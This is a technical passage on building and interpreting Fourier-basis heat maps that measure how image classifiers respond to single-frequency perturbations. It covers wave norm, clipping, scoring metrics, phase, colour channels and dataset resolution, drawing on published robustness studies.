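At 20/255, the signed wave was slightly less effective than the plain one against two of the networks. It also changed the order of the networks. GoogLeNet was the least affected by the plain wave at both sizes, but the second most affected by the signed wave, after VGG. Doubling the size of the plain wave did not change the order, so in this experiment the shape of the wave mattered more than its size for comparing networks.

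### Waves that are too small or too large

If v is too small, the whole map stays close to the clean error, and any remaining variation may be sampling noise. If v is too large, the map saturates, so many cells reach the ceiling and the differences between them disappear. Yin and colleagues saw this at norm 40, where two ImageNet networks had error rates of at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map. Such a map can still show where the error falls towards the edges, but the centre has almost no detail. At norm 24, some waves still brought accuracy below 10%, although people could recognise the pictures. At the standard norm of 15.7, the worst waves left accuracy somewhat below 30%, so the map had room to show differences.

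On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of norm 4 is already large for a naturally trained network. Yin and colleagues found such a network highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies at that size, and waves of norm 1 were enough for Soklaski and colleagues to see strong contrasts. A network trained with noise may show its weak frequencies only at norm 4 or more, so no single v suits both kinds of network.

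The simplest remedy is to make maps at several sizes, such as norms 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10. This takes five times as much computation as one map, though a coarser grid of frequencies can offset this. Features that appear at only one size should be interpreted cautiously. If the classifier is more sensitive to one frequency than another at small v but the order reverses as v grows, that is also a finding.

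Another approach is to find the smallest v that raises the error rate to a set level. For the linear classifier in the first table, an error rate of 25% requires norms of 20, 4 and 2 for the three waves. The inverses of these thresholds, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5, are proportional to the responses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. For a linear classifier, a map of these thresholds therefore recovers the relative responses without saturation, which no map at a fixed perturbation size can do.

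Vision scientists measure human sight in this way. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the procedure to language models that also accept images. They showed each model random noise filtered to a narrow band of frequencies, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether it contained a pattern. For each frequency they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at contrast c:

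P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches one half, which works out as α · (ln 2)^(1/β), and the sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. The results separated the models clearly. Some were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, while others had flat curves or ones that ran in a single direction.

These models had to detect a pattern, whereas a heat map records how often a pattern disrupts the recognition of something else. The curve needs a small change for that purpose, because a classifier's error rate starts at the clean error E₀ and levels off at some ceiling E₁:

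error(v) = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) · (1 − exp(−(v/α)^β))

Repeated halving needs fewer classifications. It tests the middle of a range of norms, keeps the half that contains the threshold, and repeats. Eight rounds narrow a range from 0 to 8 down to about 0.03. With 1,000 images and 514 waves, that takes about 4.1 million classifications, fewer than one fixed-size map on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Halving relies on the error rate rising steadily with v, which a few complete curves can help check. If a frequency never reaches the target, its entry should be "above the largest norm tested".

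### What clipping does to the wave

Clipping removes part of the wave in very dark and very bright areas. At norm 4 on CIFAR-10, it affects pixels within 0.177 of either end of the range.

The extreme case is an all-black image, on which only the crests survive. The clipped wave then has this Fourier series:

A/π + (A/2) · cos θ + (2A/3π) · cos 2θ − …

Clipping removes half the energy, so the norm falls from v to about 0.71v. The component at the intended frequency has half its original height, and the term A/π is a uniform brightening of the whole image. Of the remaining energy, 50% is at the intended frequency, about 41% is in the brightening and the rest is in harmonics. On dark images, a cell therefore partly reflects the classifier's reaction to a change in overall brightness. The same happens on bright images, except that clipping darkens them. A uniform mid-grey image has no clipping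 until the amplitude passes 0.5, which corresponds to a norm of 11.3 on CIFAR-10 and 79 on ImageNet.

An experimenter can compensate for the lost size. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find the scale η at which a pattern δ has exactly the desired norm after clipping. Let room_k be the distance that pixel k can move in the direction of δ_k before it reaches 0 or 1. The squared norm after clipping is then

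Σ min(η² · δ_k², room_k²)

This sum is a piecewise linear function of η², with a bend wherever another pixel reaches its limit. One can therefore find the exact answer without trial and error by sorting the pixels by the value of η² at which each reaches its limit.

Suppose four pixels should each change by 0.2, which gives a norm of 0.4. If one of them can change by only 0.1 before it is clipped, the norm falls to about 0.36. The other three then have to change by about 0.224 each to bring it back to 0.4, since 3 · 0.224² + 0.1² ≈ 0.4².

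Rescaling the wave restores its norm after clipping but not its shape. On the all-black image, the component at the intended frequency rises from 50% to 71% of its planned amplitude, and the brightening grows by the same factor. Rauber and Bethge were concerned with adversarial noise, whose total size matters more than its frequency content. For a heat map, it may be better to leave the wave unscaled and report the average norm after clipping.

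Another option is to skip clipping. Yin and colleagues don't include it in their definition and mention it only for their experiments with altered training images. Without clipping, the wave keeps its exact frequency and norm, and most networks accept pixel values slightly below 0 or above 1. But ordinary image files contain no such values, so the map partly describes inputs that the classifier would never receive. At small norms, the maps with and without clipping should be nearly the same, and a large difference between them means that v is too large for the dataset.

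### Absolute and relative size

A standard heat map gives every wave the same norm, but photographs have more energy at some frequencies than at others. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, a 2022 paper on the frequency sensitivity of convolutional networks, notes that the variance of images' Fourier coefficients follows a power law in frequency.

In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) scaled several kinds of noise and adversarial perturbation to 10% of the image's energy, then divided the image's energy at each frequency by the perturbation's. This ratio fell steeply as frequency increased, and at high enough frequencies the perturbations had more energy than the image.

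The same holds for single waves of equal norm, because images have strong content at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones. A bright outer region in a heat map may therefore mean only that the added wave was far larger than anything the network normally receives at that frequency.

An alternative is to make each wave's norm proportional to the typical strength of that frequency in the dataset:

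v(i,j) = c · σ(i,j)

where σ(i,j) is the average magnitude of the images' Fourier coefficients at (i,j) and c is a constant. This can reverse the result. Suppose that typical magnitudes halve whenever the frequency doubles, and that a linear classifier has a response of 0.2 to a wave with 1 cycle per image and 1.0 to a wave with 16 cycles. With norm 4 for both, the score changes by 0.8 and 4.0, and the classifier looks weak against fine patterns. With relative sizes, the slow wave keeps its norm of 4 but the fast one gets 0.25. The changes are then 0.8 and 0.25, and the classifier looks weak against slow patterns.

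The two versions answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Equal absolute size suits questions about random pixel noise, which has the same expected energy at every frequency, and about attackers with a fixed ℓ2 budget. Relative size is closer to a loss of contrast, which shrinks every wave in the image except the zero-frequency one by the same fraction. The power law is also the reason for one of the steps that *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* uses to turn raw gradients into sensitivity curves.

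It can also help to express v as a share of the image's total energy, as Luo and colleagues do. If a channel has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a perturbation of norm 4 on CIFAR-10 has about 6% of the channel's energy, and one of norm 15.7 on ImageNet has about 2%. The perturbation is larger relative to the visible detail, because much of an image's energy comes from its average brightness.

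### Choosing the score

The error rate is the most common score and the easiest to understand. Subtracting the clean error from it gives the excess error. The subtraction changes only the labels on the colour scale within one map, but it can change which network looks more robust when you compare networks.

Two networks can rank differently by error rate and by excess error, which is the increase over the error rate on clean images. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, Yin and colleagues found an error rate of 17.8% for a naturally trained network and 23.0% for an adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained network also made more mistakes on clean images, so its excess error was only 10.3 percentage points, compared with 14.0 for the naturally trained network. The same calculation applies to each cell of a heat map. Error rate is the better score for a user who needs correct answers,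 and excess error is better for a researcher who wants to know how much harm the alteration does.

Excess error slightly favours networks that already have a high error, because their error has less room to rise. With a ceiling of 90%, the naturally trained network's error could rise by about 86 points and the adversarially trained network's by about 77. The measured increases are 16% and 13% of those maximums, so the naturally trained network still does worse, but by a smaller margin.

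Relative scores, such as the percentage rises in error in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, depend on the unpruned network's error rate, which is the divisor. For Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, the average rise was 9.5% in the low band and 3.8% in the high band. The divisor could explain this difference without any greater weakness at low frequencies. If the unpruned network's error rate were 20% in the low band and 50% in the high band, a rise of 1.9 percentage points in each would produce both figures. The score also includes any loss of accuracy on clean images. Another method, AdaSAP, had an average rise of 14.7%, but its clean error had gone up from 3.9% to 10.4%, so some of that rise may have little to do with the waves.

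The fool ratio needs no correct labels, which makes it useful for unlabelled images. Because it counts every changed prediction, it can rank networks differently from the excess error, as two hypothetical networks show:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4% | 13% |
| Right answers that become wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong answers that become right | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong answers that change to another wrong class | 0% | 3% |
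| Error rate with the wave | 14% | 17% |
| Excess error | 10 points | 4 points |
| Fool ratio | 10% | 15% |

Network B looks better by excess error but worse by fool ratio. The fool ratio is the right choice if stable answers matter for their own sake, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy when the networks' clean errors are very different.

A perturbation can change the loss without changing the prediction. The usual loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If a wave lowers p from 0.99 to 0.60, the error rate doesn't change but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. This makes loss maps informative at small norms, where error maps are flat. At large norms, the loss can keep rising after the error rate has reached its ceiling.

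The disadvantage is that the loss depends on how confident a network is. For example, two networks for a two-class problem that always make the same predictions have identical error maps, but their losses differ if the gap between the two logits is 2 in one network and 4 in the other. When 1% of their answers are wrong, their average losses are 0.15 and 0.06, so the more confident network looks better. When a wave makes half the answers wrong, the losses are 1.13 and 2.02, so the more confident network looks worse.

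Output change, the score used in layer maps, does not depend on the margin. For the linear classifier, it equals v · |⟨w,U⟩|, the left side of the condition for an error.

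## Choosing the phase and the colour of the perturbation

Two maps of the same network can differ even with the same norm, score and images, because the waves may differ in phase or colour. Phase determines where the crests lie, and colour depends on how the waves in the red, green and blue channels relate to each other.

### How phase changes a filter's response

Yin and colleagues' definition of a basis image allows a cosine wave of any phase φ. The random sign adds little variation in phase, because −cos θ equals cos(θ + π). A map with one fixed phase and random signs therefore tests only two phases, half a cycle apart.

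The linear classifier from the previous section shows what such a map can miss. Its response to a wave is ⟨w,U⟩, where w is its grid of weights. Write θ for 2π(i·m/d1 + j·n/d2), the angle of the wave at row m and column n, and define the unitary Fourier transform of w, which is scaled so that it preserves norms:

ŵ(i,j) = (1/√(d1·d2)) · Σ w(m,n) · exp(−√−1·θ)

A cosine is the real part (Re) of a complex exponential, so

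⟨w,U⟩ = √(2/(d1·d2)) · Σ w(m,n) · cos(θ + φ) = √(2/(d1·d2)) · Re[exp(√−1·φ) · Σ w(m,n) · exp(√−1·θ)]

The weights are real, so the last sum is √(d1·d2) times the complex conjugate of ŵ(i,j). This gives

⟨w,U⟩ = √2 · |ŵ(i,j)| · cos(φ − arg ŵ(i,j))

where arg ŵ(i,j) is the phase that the filter responds to most strongly. At that phase the response is √2 · |ŵ(i,j)|. A quarter of a cycle away it is zero, however large |ŵ(i,j)| may be, and a random sign cannot help because it only multiplies zero by −1. A third of all phases give less than half the full response.

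Two phases a quarter-cycle apart are enough to recover the full strength. The responses contain the cosine and sine of the phase difference, respectively, so the squared responses add up to 2 · |ŵ(i,j)|².

The phase can have a large effect on a cell's error rate. In the earlier example, the margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the full response is 1.0 and v is 4, the error rate is 48.9% at the best-matched phase, 39.8% an eighth of a cycle away, and 2.3%, the clean error rate, a quarter of a cycle away.

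The four frequencies that are their own mirror image have no phase to choose. At these frequencies, θ is a multiple of π at every pixel, so cos(θ + φ) equals +cos φ or −cos φ. Changing φ changes only the height and sign of the pattern, and scaling to norm 1 removes the change in height. A pure sine is zero at every pixel, which leaves nothing to scale. A program that divides by the norm anyway may divide by zero or enlarge tiny rounding errors into a meaningless pattern of norm 1. Using the cosine with φ = 0 for these four cells avoids both problems.

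### Phases in published maps and software

Tsuzuku and Sato build their wave by giving two mirrored complex waves the coefficients 1 + √−1 and 1 − √−1. The first coefficient has an angle of 45 degrees, so the sum is proportional to cos(θ + π/4), which fixes the phase at an eighth of a cycle. Someone who builds waves with an inverse Fourier transform also chooses a phase, perhaps without noticing, through the values they put in the two mirrored entries. Putting 1 in both gives φ = 0.

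With this choice, running the algorithm for the mirrored cell swaps the two coefficients, which turns cos(θ + π/4) into cos(θ − π/4). These waves are a quarter-cycle apart, so computing both cells, rather than copying one into the other, captures a linear filter's full response.

The rAI-toolbox documentation shows 3 × 3 basis images with the values 0.33, 0.12 and −0.46. The amplitude on this grid is √(2/9), or 0.471, and the values are that amplitude times the cosines of −45, 75 and 195 degrees. The default wave is therefore shifted by an eighth of a cycle, even though the phase parameter, `factor_2pi_phase_shift`, is set to 0. The parameter adds to this shift, and a value of 0.5 adds half a cycle.

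This probably explains an apparent inconsistency in the work of Soklaski and colleagues, who define their waves with a common phase of π/4 but report a phase shift of three quarters of a cycle for all tests. If three quarters of a cycle were the total phase, every test wave would be a pure sine and the self-mirrored waves would vanish. They survive if the shift is added to the π/4 already in the definition.

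Soklaski and colleagues chose the test phase because they had not used it in training. They trained one network on images with added waves at phases of 0, one third and two thirds of a cycle. At norm 2, it had a mean error rate of 9% on the test waves, compared with 46% for an ordinarily trained network. Robustness evidently carried over to a new phase, but the test was not very demanding, because the three training phases already covered every direction that a linear filter could respond to. Any wave is a weighted sum of two other waves of the same frequency, unless those two are half a cycle apart.

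Neither the paper by Yin and colleagues nor the documentation of their code on GitVerse gives the phase used for their 2019 maps. Soklaski and colleagues describe their own implementation as equivalent. If the equivalence extends to phase, the 2019 maps used a phase of an eighth of a cycle. A user can find the phase that any program uses by taking the Fourier transform of one basis image and reading the angle of the entry at (i,j).

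*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) defines the waves used in training as sines, with π/4 inside the bracket that the frequency multiplies. Taken literally, the formula gives each frequency a different phase. The bracket may be misplaced, but a reader who copied the formula would get different waves from one who assumed a constant phase of π/4, an eighth of a cycle.

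### A layer that keeps every second pixel

A convolutional layer applies its filter at every position, which makes it less sensitive to phase than a filter with one weight per pixel of the whole image. If the borders wrap around and the layer skips no positions, shifting the wave by a whole number of pixels only shifts the output. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore call their perturbations "shift-invariant". But most networks shrink the image as they process it, which makes them depend on phase again.

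The simplest case is a layer that keeps every second pixel. Suppose it receives a wave that repeats every four pixels, with height 1, and keeps the first and third pixels of each repeat:

| Phase | Four neighbouring pixels | Pixels kept | Share of the wave's energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, −1 | 100% |
| One eighth of a cycle | 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | 50% |
| One quarter of a cycle | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0% |

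The layer preserves the wave at one phase and removes it at another, although its frequency and norm are the same. A layer that kept the second and fourth pixels instead would reverse the result.

A proof by Tsuzuku and Sato about layers that skip pixels explains why. Keeping every second pixel of a 32-pixel row leaves 16, and any two frequencies that differ by 16 then become the same pattern. The wave in the table has 8 cycles, so its mirrored components are at 8 and −8, which are 16 apart. They become the same frequency and either reinforce or cancel each other, depending on φ. A wave with 5 cycles has components at 5 and −5, which stay separate, so the layer keeps half of the wave's energy at any phase.

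On a 32 × 32 grid, 12 cells behave like the wave in the table, not counting the four self-mirrored ones. The number rises to 60 if the network shrinks the image twice, keeping only one pixel in four in each direction.

Complete cancellation is less likely in a real network. Its layers usually filter the image before they skip pixels, and each filter shifts the wave by a different amount, so skipping pixels can remove the wave from some filters' outputs while leaving it in others. Many residual networks contain shortcut connections that keep every second pixel without mixing neighbours, but these act on intermediate layers rather than on the image.

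### When averaging over images removes the effect

Because a heat map averages over many images, the phase does not matter if the network's prediction stays the same when an image shifts sideways and the dataset contains every image equally often in every position. Shifting the wave is then equivalent to shifting the images the opposite way, which does not change the average. This argument covers only shifts by whole pixels, so for a wave that repeats every four pixels, phases of 0 and one quarter of a cycle are equivalent, but 0 and one eighth need not be.

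Real networks and datasets meet these conditions only approximately. Photographers tend to put the sky at the top and the subject in the middle, and the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are all centred. A linear classifier is the extreme case because it uses the same weights for every image, so averaging over images does not cancel out its preference for a particular phase.

Standard training reduces the effect of phase more at high frequencies than at low ones. For CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and Sato padded each training image by four pixels on every side and cropped it at random, which shifts the image by up to four pixels in any direction. Four pixels is a full cycle of a wave that repeats every four pixels, but only an eighth of a cycle of a wave that spans the 32-pixel image. Phase is therefore most likely to matter near zero frequency, which is also where Yin and colleagues reported a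 subtle weakness in networks trained with noise or adversarial examples.

Averaging the error rates from two phases only partly solves the problem, because error rates do not add up the way squared responses do. In the linear example, the average is 25.6% if the two phases are 0 and 90 degrees from the preferred one, but 39.8% if they are 45 and 135 degrees from it. With four phases spaced an eighth of a cycle apart, the corresponding averages are 32.7% and 31.9%.

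Drawing a new random phase for each image takes less computation. It needs no more classifications than a fixed phase, and the value in each cell then estimates the average over all phases. Reusing the same random phases for every network keeps comparisons fair. However, an average is the wrong summary for studying attacks, since an attacker would choose the most damaging phase.

No published study appears to compare heat maps of one network at several phases, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Testing thirty frequencies at four phases on 1,000 images would take 120,000 classifications, or only about two minutes at 1,000 images per second. The lowest frequencies and those that repeat every four or eight pixels are natural choices.

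### Grey waves and coloured waves

Tsuzuku and Sato add the same wave to all three colour channels. Red, green and blue rise and fall together, so the stripes are lighter and darker but the colour balance hardly changes. They chose this grey wave, though their theory allows any mix of colours.

Yin and colleagues perturb each channel independently, which in practice means one random sign per channel. Three signs have eight equally likely combinations, which form four pairs of opposites:

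- All three signs agree, which gives a grey wave.
- Blue differs from the other two, which gives yellowish and bluish stripes.
- Green differs, which gives magenta and green stripes.
- Red differs, which gives cyan and red stripes.

A quarter of the draws are therefore grey. In the others, the three channels average to a wave a third as high, so the grey part has one ninth of the energy. The expected share of energy on the grey axis is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 1/9 = 1/3. Grey waves and independently signed waves have the same total norm, √3 · v, so a difference between their maps comes from colour rather than size.

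Grey waves miss the sensitivity of filters that compare colours, while waves with independent signs in each channel understate the response of filters for brightness. Suppose one filter adds up its responses to the three channels and another subtracts green from red, with a response of 1 to the wave in each channel used. A grey wave gives a response of 3 in the first filter and 0 in the second. The three coloured patterns give responses of size 1 in the first filter, and of size 2 in the second whenever red and green have opposite signs.

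The phrase "perturb every channel independently" also has other meanings. In the heat maps of Vaish and colleagues, r is a random number between −1 and 1, and both r and v differ between channels. The grey share is still one third on average, but the waves are weaker than they would be with random signs at the same v. In their training images, they give each channel a wave with its own frequency and direction, so the resulting image doesn't correspond to any single cell of a heat map.

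Other choices separate brightness from colour more cleanly. The multipliers below all give the same total norm, √3 · v, when applied to v · U in the red, green and blue channels:

| Colour of the wave | Red, green, blue | Share of energy on the grey axis |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| Independent signs | ±1, ±1, ±1 | 33% on average |
| Red channel only | 1.73, 0, 0 | 33% |
| Red against green | 1.22, −1.22, 0 | 0% |
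| Yellow against blue | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 0% |

The grey, red–green and yellow–blue directions are perpendicular to one another, so three maps cover every mix of colours without overlap. Vision scientists use similar axes. The code for *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks* (2023), by Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner, can test luminance (brightness), red–green and yellow–blue separately, according to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. A single-channel wave is easy to program but harder to interpret, because it changes brightness and colour at once.

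### What measurements of colour show

The most direct evidence comes from Soklaski and colleagues, who made heat maps with both grey and independently signed waves for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Grey waves tended to cause more errors at high frequencies, and independently signed waves at middle and low frequencies.

The choice also affected how robust a training method appeared. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image. With independent signs, the AugMix network looked somewhat more robust than the ordinarily trained one. But high-frequency grey waves of norm 2 raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 to about 80%. Soklaski and colleagues point out that earlier work using only independent signs had missed this weakness.

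One likely reason is that fine detail in photographs consists mostly of brightness variation, so networks learn to rely more on fine brightness patterns than on fine colour patterns. *JLD* (2026) offers indirect support. It tests a measure of how different two images look, computed from a network's derivatives without human judgements. This measure gave much less weight to fine colour stripes than the network's raw early features did, though it was still more sensitive than human vision to the finest ones. The test concerned perceived difference rather than classification error, so it does not show which waves would change a prediction.

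Research on adversarial perturbations also points towards brightness, but does not address single frequencies. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020) compares original and attacked versions of 5,000 ImageNet images. The perturbations were about equally large in red, green and blue. After conversion to YCbCr, a format that separates brightness (Y) from two colour differences (Cb and Cr), they were consistently largest in Y. Part of this difference comes from the conversion. With the common formula Y = 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B, noise that is independent in each channel also ends up slightly larger in Y, at 0.67 of its original norm compared with 0.62 in Cb and 0.66 in Cr, so only a clearly larger gap shows that attacks favour brightness.

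*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation* (2023) varies how much of the perturbation goes into each channel. Attacks built to fool one network worked better on others when more of the perturbation went into Y. Shifting it towards either colour-difference channel made them less effective by a similar amount.

Y differs from the grey axis because it gives green about five times the weight of blue. In Y, the yellow–blue pattern from the random signs has 77% of the height of a grey wave, the cyan–red pattern 40% and the magenta–green pattern only 17%. A paper that separates "brightness" from "colour" therefore needs to give the formula it uses.

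No published study appears to map classification error separately for grey, red–green and yellow–blue waves. It is therefore unclear whether the damage from low-frequency waves with independent signs in each colour channel comes from colour in general or from one pair of colours. A related choice arises in measures based on input gradients when they average over colour channels.

### What a paper should report

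A paper should give the formula for the wave, including its phase, and say whether the phase is fixed or changes from image to image. For colour, it should give the multiplier for each channel, or the distribution it comes from, and say whether the norm applies to each channel separately or to all three together. It should also say whether mirrored cells are copies or separate measurements, and how the program handles the four self-mirrored frequencies.

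A random phase for each image is the better default for a new map, unless the aim is to reproduce an older map or find a single pattern that works as an attack. The results of Soklaski and colleagues on colour justify making two maps, one with grey waves and one with independent signs. If there is time for only one map, using independent signs allows comparison with the results of Yin and colleagues, but a low error rate at high frequencies then needs a check with grey waves before anyone calls the network robust there.

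## Choosing the dataset, image size and preprocessing

A heat map depends on the images, even with the same wave settings. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped networks on six datasets and found that the sensitive regions were in different places, and that in some cases there were none.

### Results on six datasets

The ℓ∞ limit on the wave was 30/255 for the three simple datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). It was 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20/255 for ImageNet.

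On every dataset except MNIST, most of the convolutional networks had clear sensitive regions, which could include hundreds of frequencies. Fast adversarial perturbations against the same networks had most of their energy in those regions, and their spectra also varied with dataset and architecture. On ImageNet, the four networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies.

Tsuzuku and Sato then took the worst frequency from each map and compared it with random noise under the same ℓ∞ limit. For ImageNet, they used one frequency for all the networks. Each entry below gives the fool ratio for noise, then for the wave:

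| Dataset | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% / 0.4% | 55.8% / 90.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4% / 12.5% | 11.4% / 48.1% | 8.3% / 83.7% | 12.6% / 56.9% |
| SVHN | 3.1% / 64.9% | 5.2% / 90.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% / 63.3% | 8.1% / 82.3% | 6.8% / 72.2% | 5.4% / 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% / 83.4% | 26.4% / 93.7% | 25.9% / 95.8% | 22.5% / 72.3% |
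| ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 19.7% / 76.3% | 16.7% / 63.5% |

The Wide ResNet on MNIST shows why the random-noise control matters. The single-frequency perturbation had a fool ratio of 90.2%, but random noise alone changed 55.8% of the predictions. This network is fragile to many kinds of change, so a bright cell in its map is weak evidence of a problem with that cell's frequency. The other three networks hardly reacted to either perturbation on MNIST, so the dataset is not the cause.

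Clipping may be part of the reason. MNIST digits are white on a black background, where clipping removes the negative half of any perturbation and so brightens the background. At a limit of 30/255, a clipped wave raises the background by about 9 steps out of 255 on average, and uniform noise, if clipped too, raises it by about 7. A network trained only on pure black backgrounds might react to this brightening, whatever the pattern. Adding a constant grey of the same average brightness would test this.

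The VGG on SVHN, by contrast, has a fool ratio of 0.0% for both perturbations, while the same wave test changed at least half of the other networks' predictions. The VGG may be very robust, but a network that failed to train and gives every image the same answer would also score zero. The clean error distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reporting next to any fool ratio.

### Cycles per image and cycles per pixel

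The cells of a heat map are numbered in cycles per image, so the same number corresponds to a different stripe width in pixels when the image size changes. In a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, 16 cycles is the highest possible frequency, and the stripes repeat every two pixels. In a 224-pixel ImageNet image, stripes at 16 cycles repeat every 14 pixels, and the highest possible frequency is 112 cycles.

| Frequency | CIFAR-10 (32 pixels) | ImageNet (224 pixels) |
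|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles per image | 0.125 cycles per pixel | 0.018 cycles per pixel |
| 16 cycles per image | 0.5 (the maximum) | 0.071 |
| 31 cycles per image | does not exist | 0.138 |
| 112 cycles per image | does not exist | 0.5 (the maximum) |

Cycles per pixel suit questions about a network's filters, which cover a fixed number of pixels, while cycles per image suit questions about the content of the picture. A truck that fills the frame, for example, has the same number of cycles across it at any resolution.

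Image size matters most when a paper divides frequencies into "low" and "high". In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the low band (|i| + |j| ≤ 8) covers 145 cells, or 14% of a CIFAR-10 map. The paper leaves a similar analysis of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, to future work. On a 224-pixel grid, the same rule would cover only 0.3% of the cells. The boundary would have to rise from 8 to 56 to stay at the same number of cycles per pixel.

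The 63 × 63 window that Yin and colleagues use for ImageNet contains 7.9% of the full map's cells. It ends at 31 cycles per image, where stripes are still about seven pixels apart. In cycles per pixel, it covers roughly the same range as the central 9 × 9 cells of a CIFAR-10 map. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), a companion paper with four of the same authors, explains that ImageNet maps are restricted to lower frequencies because these are "more visually salient".

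Later papers have copied the window, which makes their use of "high frequency" ambiguous. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) uses the same window, norm and test images for ViT-B, a vision transformer, and finds it highly sensitive to "high-frequency" noise. In that map, high frequency can only mean the outer part of the window, which is in the lower third of the full frequency range along each axis.

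### Do ImageNet networks have a weak spot at middle frequencies?

The two founding papers seem to disagree about which frequencies ImageNet classifiers are most sensitive to. Yin and colleagues describe a naturally trained ResNet-50 as highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato report that sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies and that classifiers are relatively robust at high ones.

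The different frequency ranges of the maps explain most of the conflict. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped the whole spectrum, whereas Yin and colleagues' main map stops at 31 cycles per image. Sensitivity that rises from the centre and stays high up to 31 cycles could still fall somewhere between 31 and 112. In Yin and colleagues' full map at norm 40, the saturated area lies around the centre, which implies lower values further out, as Tsuzuku and Sato found.

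The size of the wave explains much less here. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet waves were only about a quarter larger, and neither size is enough to saturate a thousand-class map. Colour is also an unlikely explanation, because Tsuzuku and Sato used grey waves, and in Soklaski and colleagues' CIFAR tests grey waves caused more errors at high frequencies than independently signed waves.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, both groups mapped the full spectrum, and the waves of Yin and colleagues were about 4.5 times as large. That is enough to turn a peak into a plateau. Take the linear classifier from the section on perturbation size, with margins of mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and give it a response of 0.2 to a slow wave, 1.5 to a middle one and 1.0 to a fast one:

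| Norm | Slow wave | Middle wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 2.4% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 50.0% | 48.9% |

The map correctly shows a clear peak at the middle frequency with the smaller wave, and sensitivity to all but the lowest frequency with the larger one.

Newer work using other methods also suggests that middle frequencies matter for ImageNet classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* averages the spectra of adversarial perturbations. Its ordinarily trained ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models compared. Each spectrum is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so only their shapes can be compared.

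Both groups tested a ResNet-50, but they trained their networks separately and used different scores, so their results are not directly comparable. A full map of a single ResNet-50 at norm 15.7 would close this gap. With 1,000 images, the map would take about 25 million classifications, or seven hours at 1,000 images per second.

### Classes, clean error and image content

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 helps show how the number of classes affects sensitivity. Their images have the same size and similar content, and Tsuzuku and Sato used the same architectures and wave limit for both. Random noise changed 8.1% of the Wide ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on CIFAR-100, and 5.4% and 22.5% of the DenseNet's.

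With a hundred classes, the highest-scoring wrong class is usually closer to the correct one, so a smaller change is enough to alter the prediction. This makes the whole map brighter even if the network responds to each wave exactly as before. In the linear example, lowering the mean margin from 2 to 1 raises the clean error from 2.3% to 15.9%. The error under a wave with a response of 0.5 and a norm of 4 rises from 25% to 42%.

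The selected wave changed ten times as many of the Wide ResNet's predictions as random noise did on CIFAR-10, but only 3.5 times as many on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network's fool ratio of 93.7% is already close to the maximum of 100%, so the smaller multiple doesn't imply that this network is less frequency-selective.

The baseline error also differs between datasets. Yin and colleagues' naturally trained networks had clean errors of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.8% on ImageNet, so a cell showing 30% error is a rise of about 26 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 6 on ImageNet.

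The spectrum of the training images also affects what a network learns to use. If the strength of the waves in photographs is inversely proportional to their frequency, content at 112 cycles per image, the edge of an ImageNet map, is one seventh as strong as content at 16, the edge of a CIFAR-10 map. The edge of a CIFAR-10 map therefore covers detail that is fairly strong in the original scene, such as the outline of a wheel, while the edge of an ImageNet map covers much fainter detail. This could be why Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was sensitive up to the edge and ImageNet networks were not.

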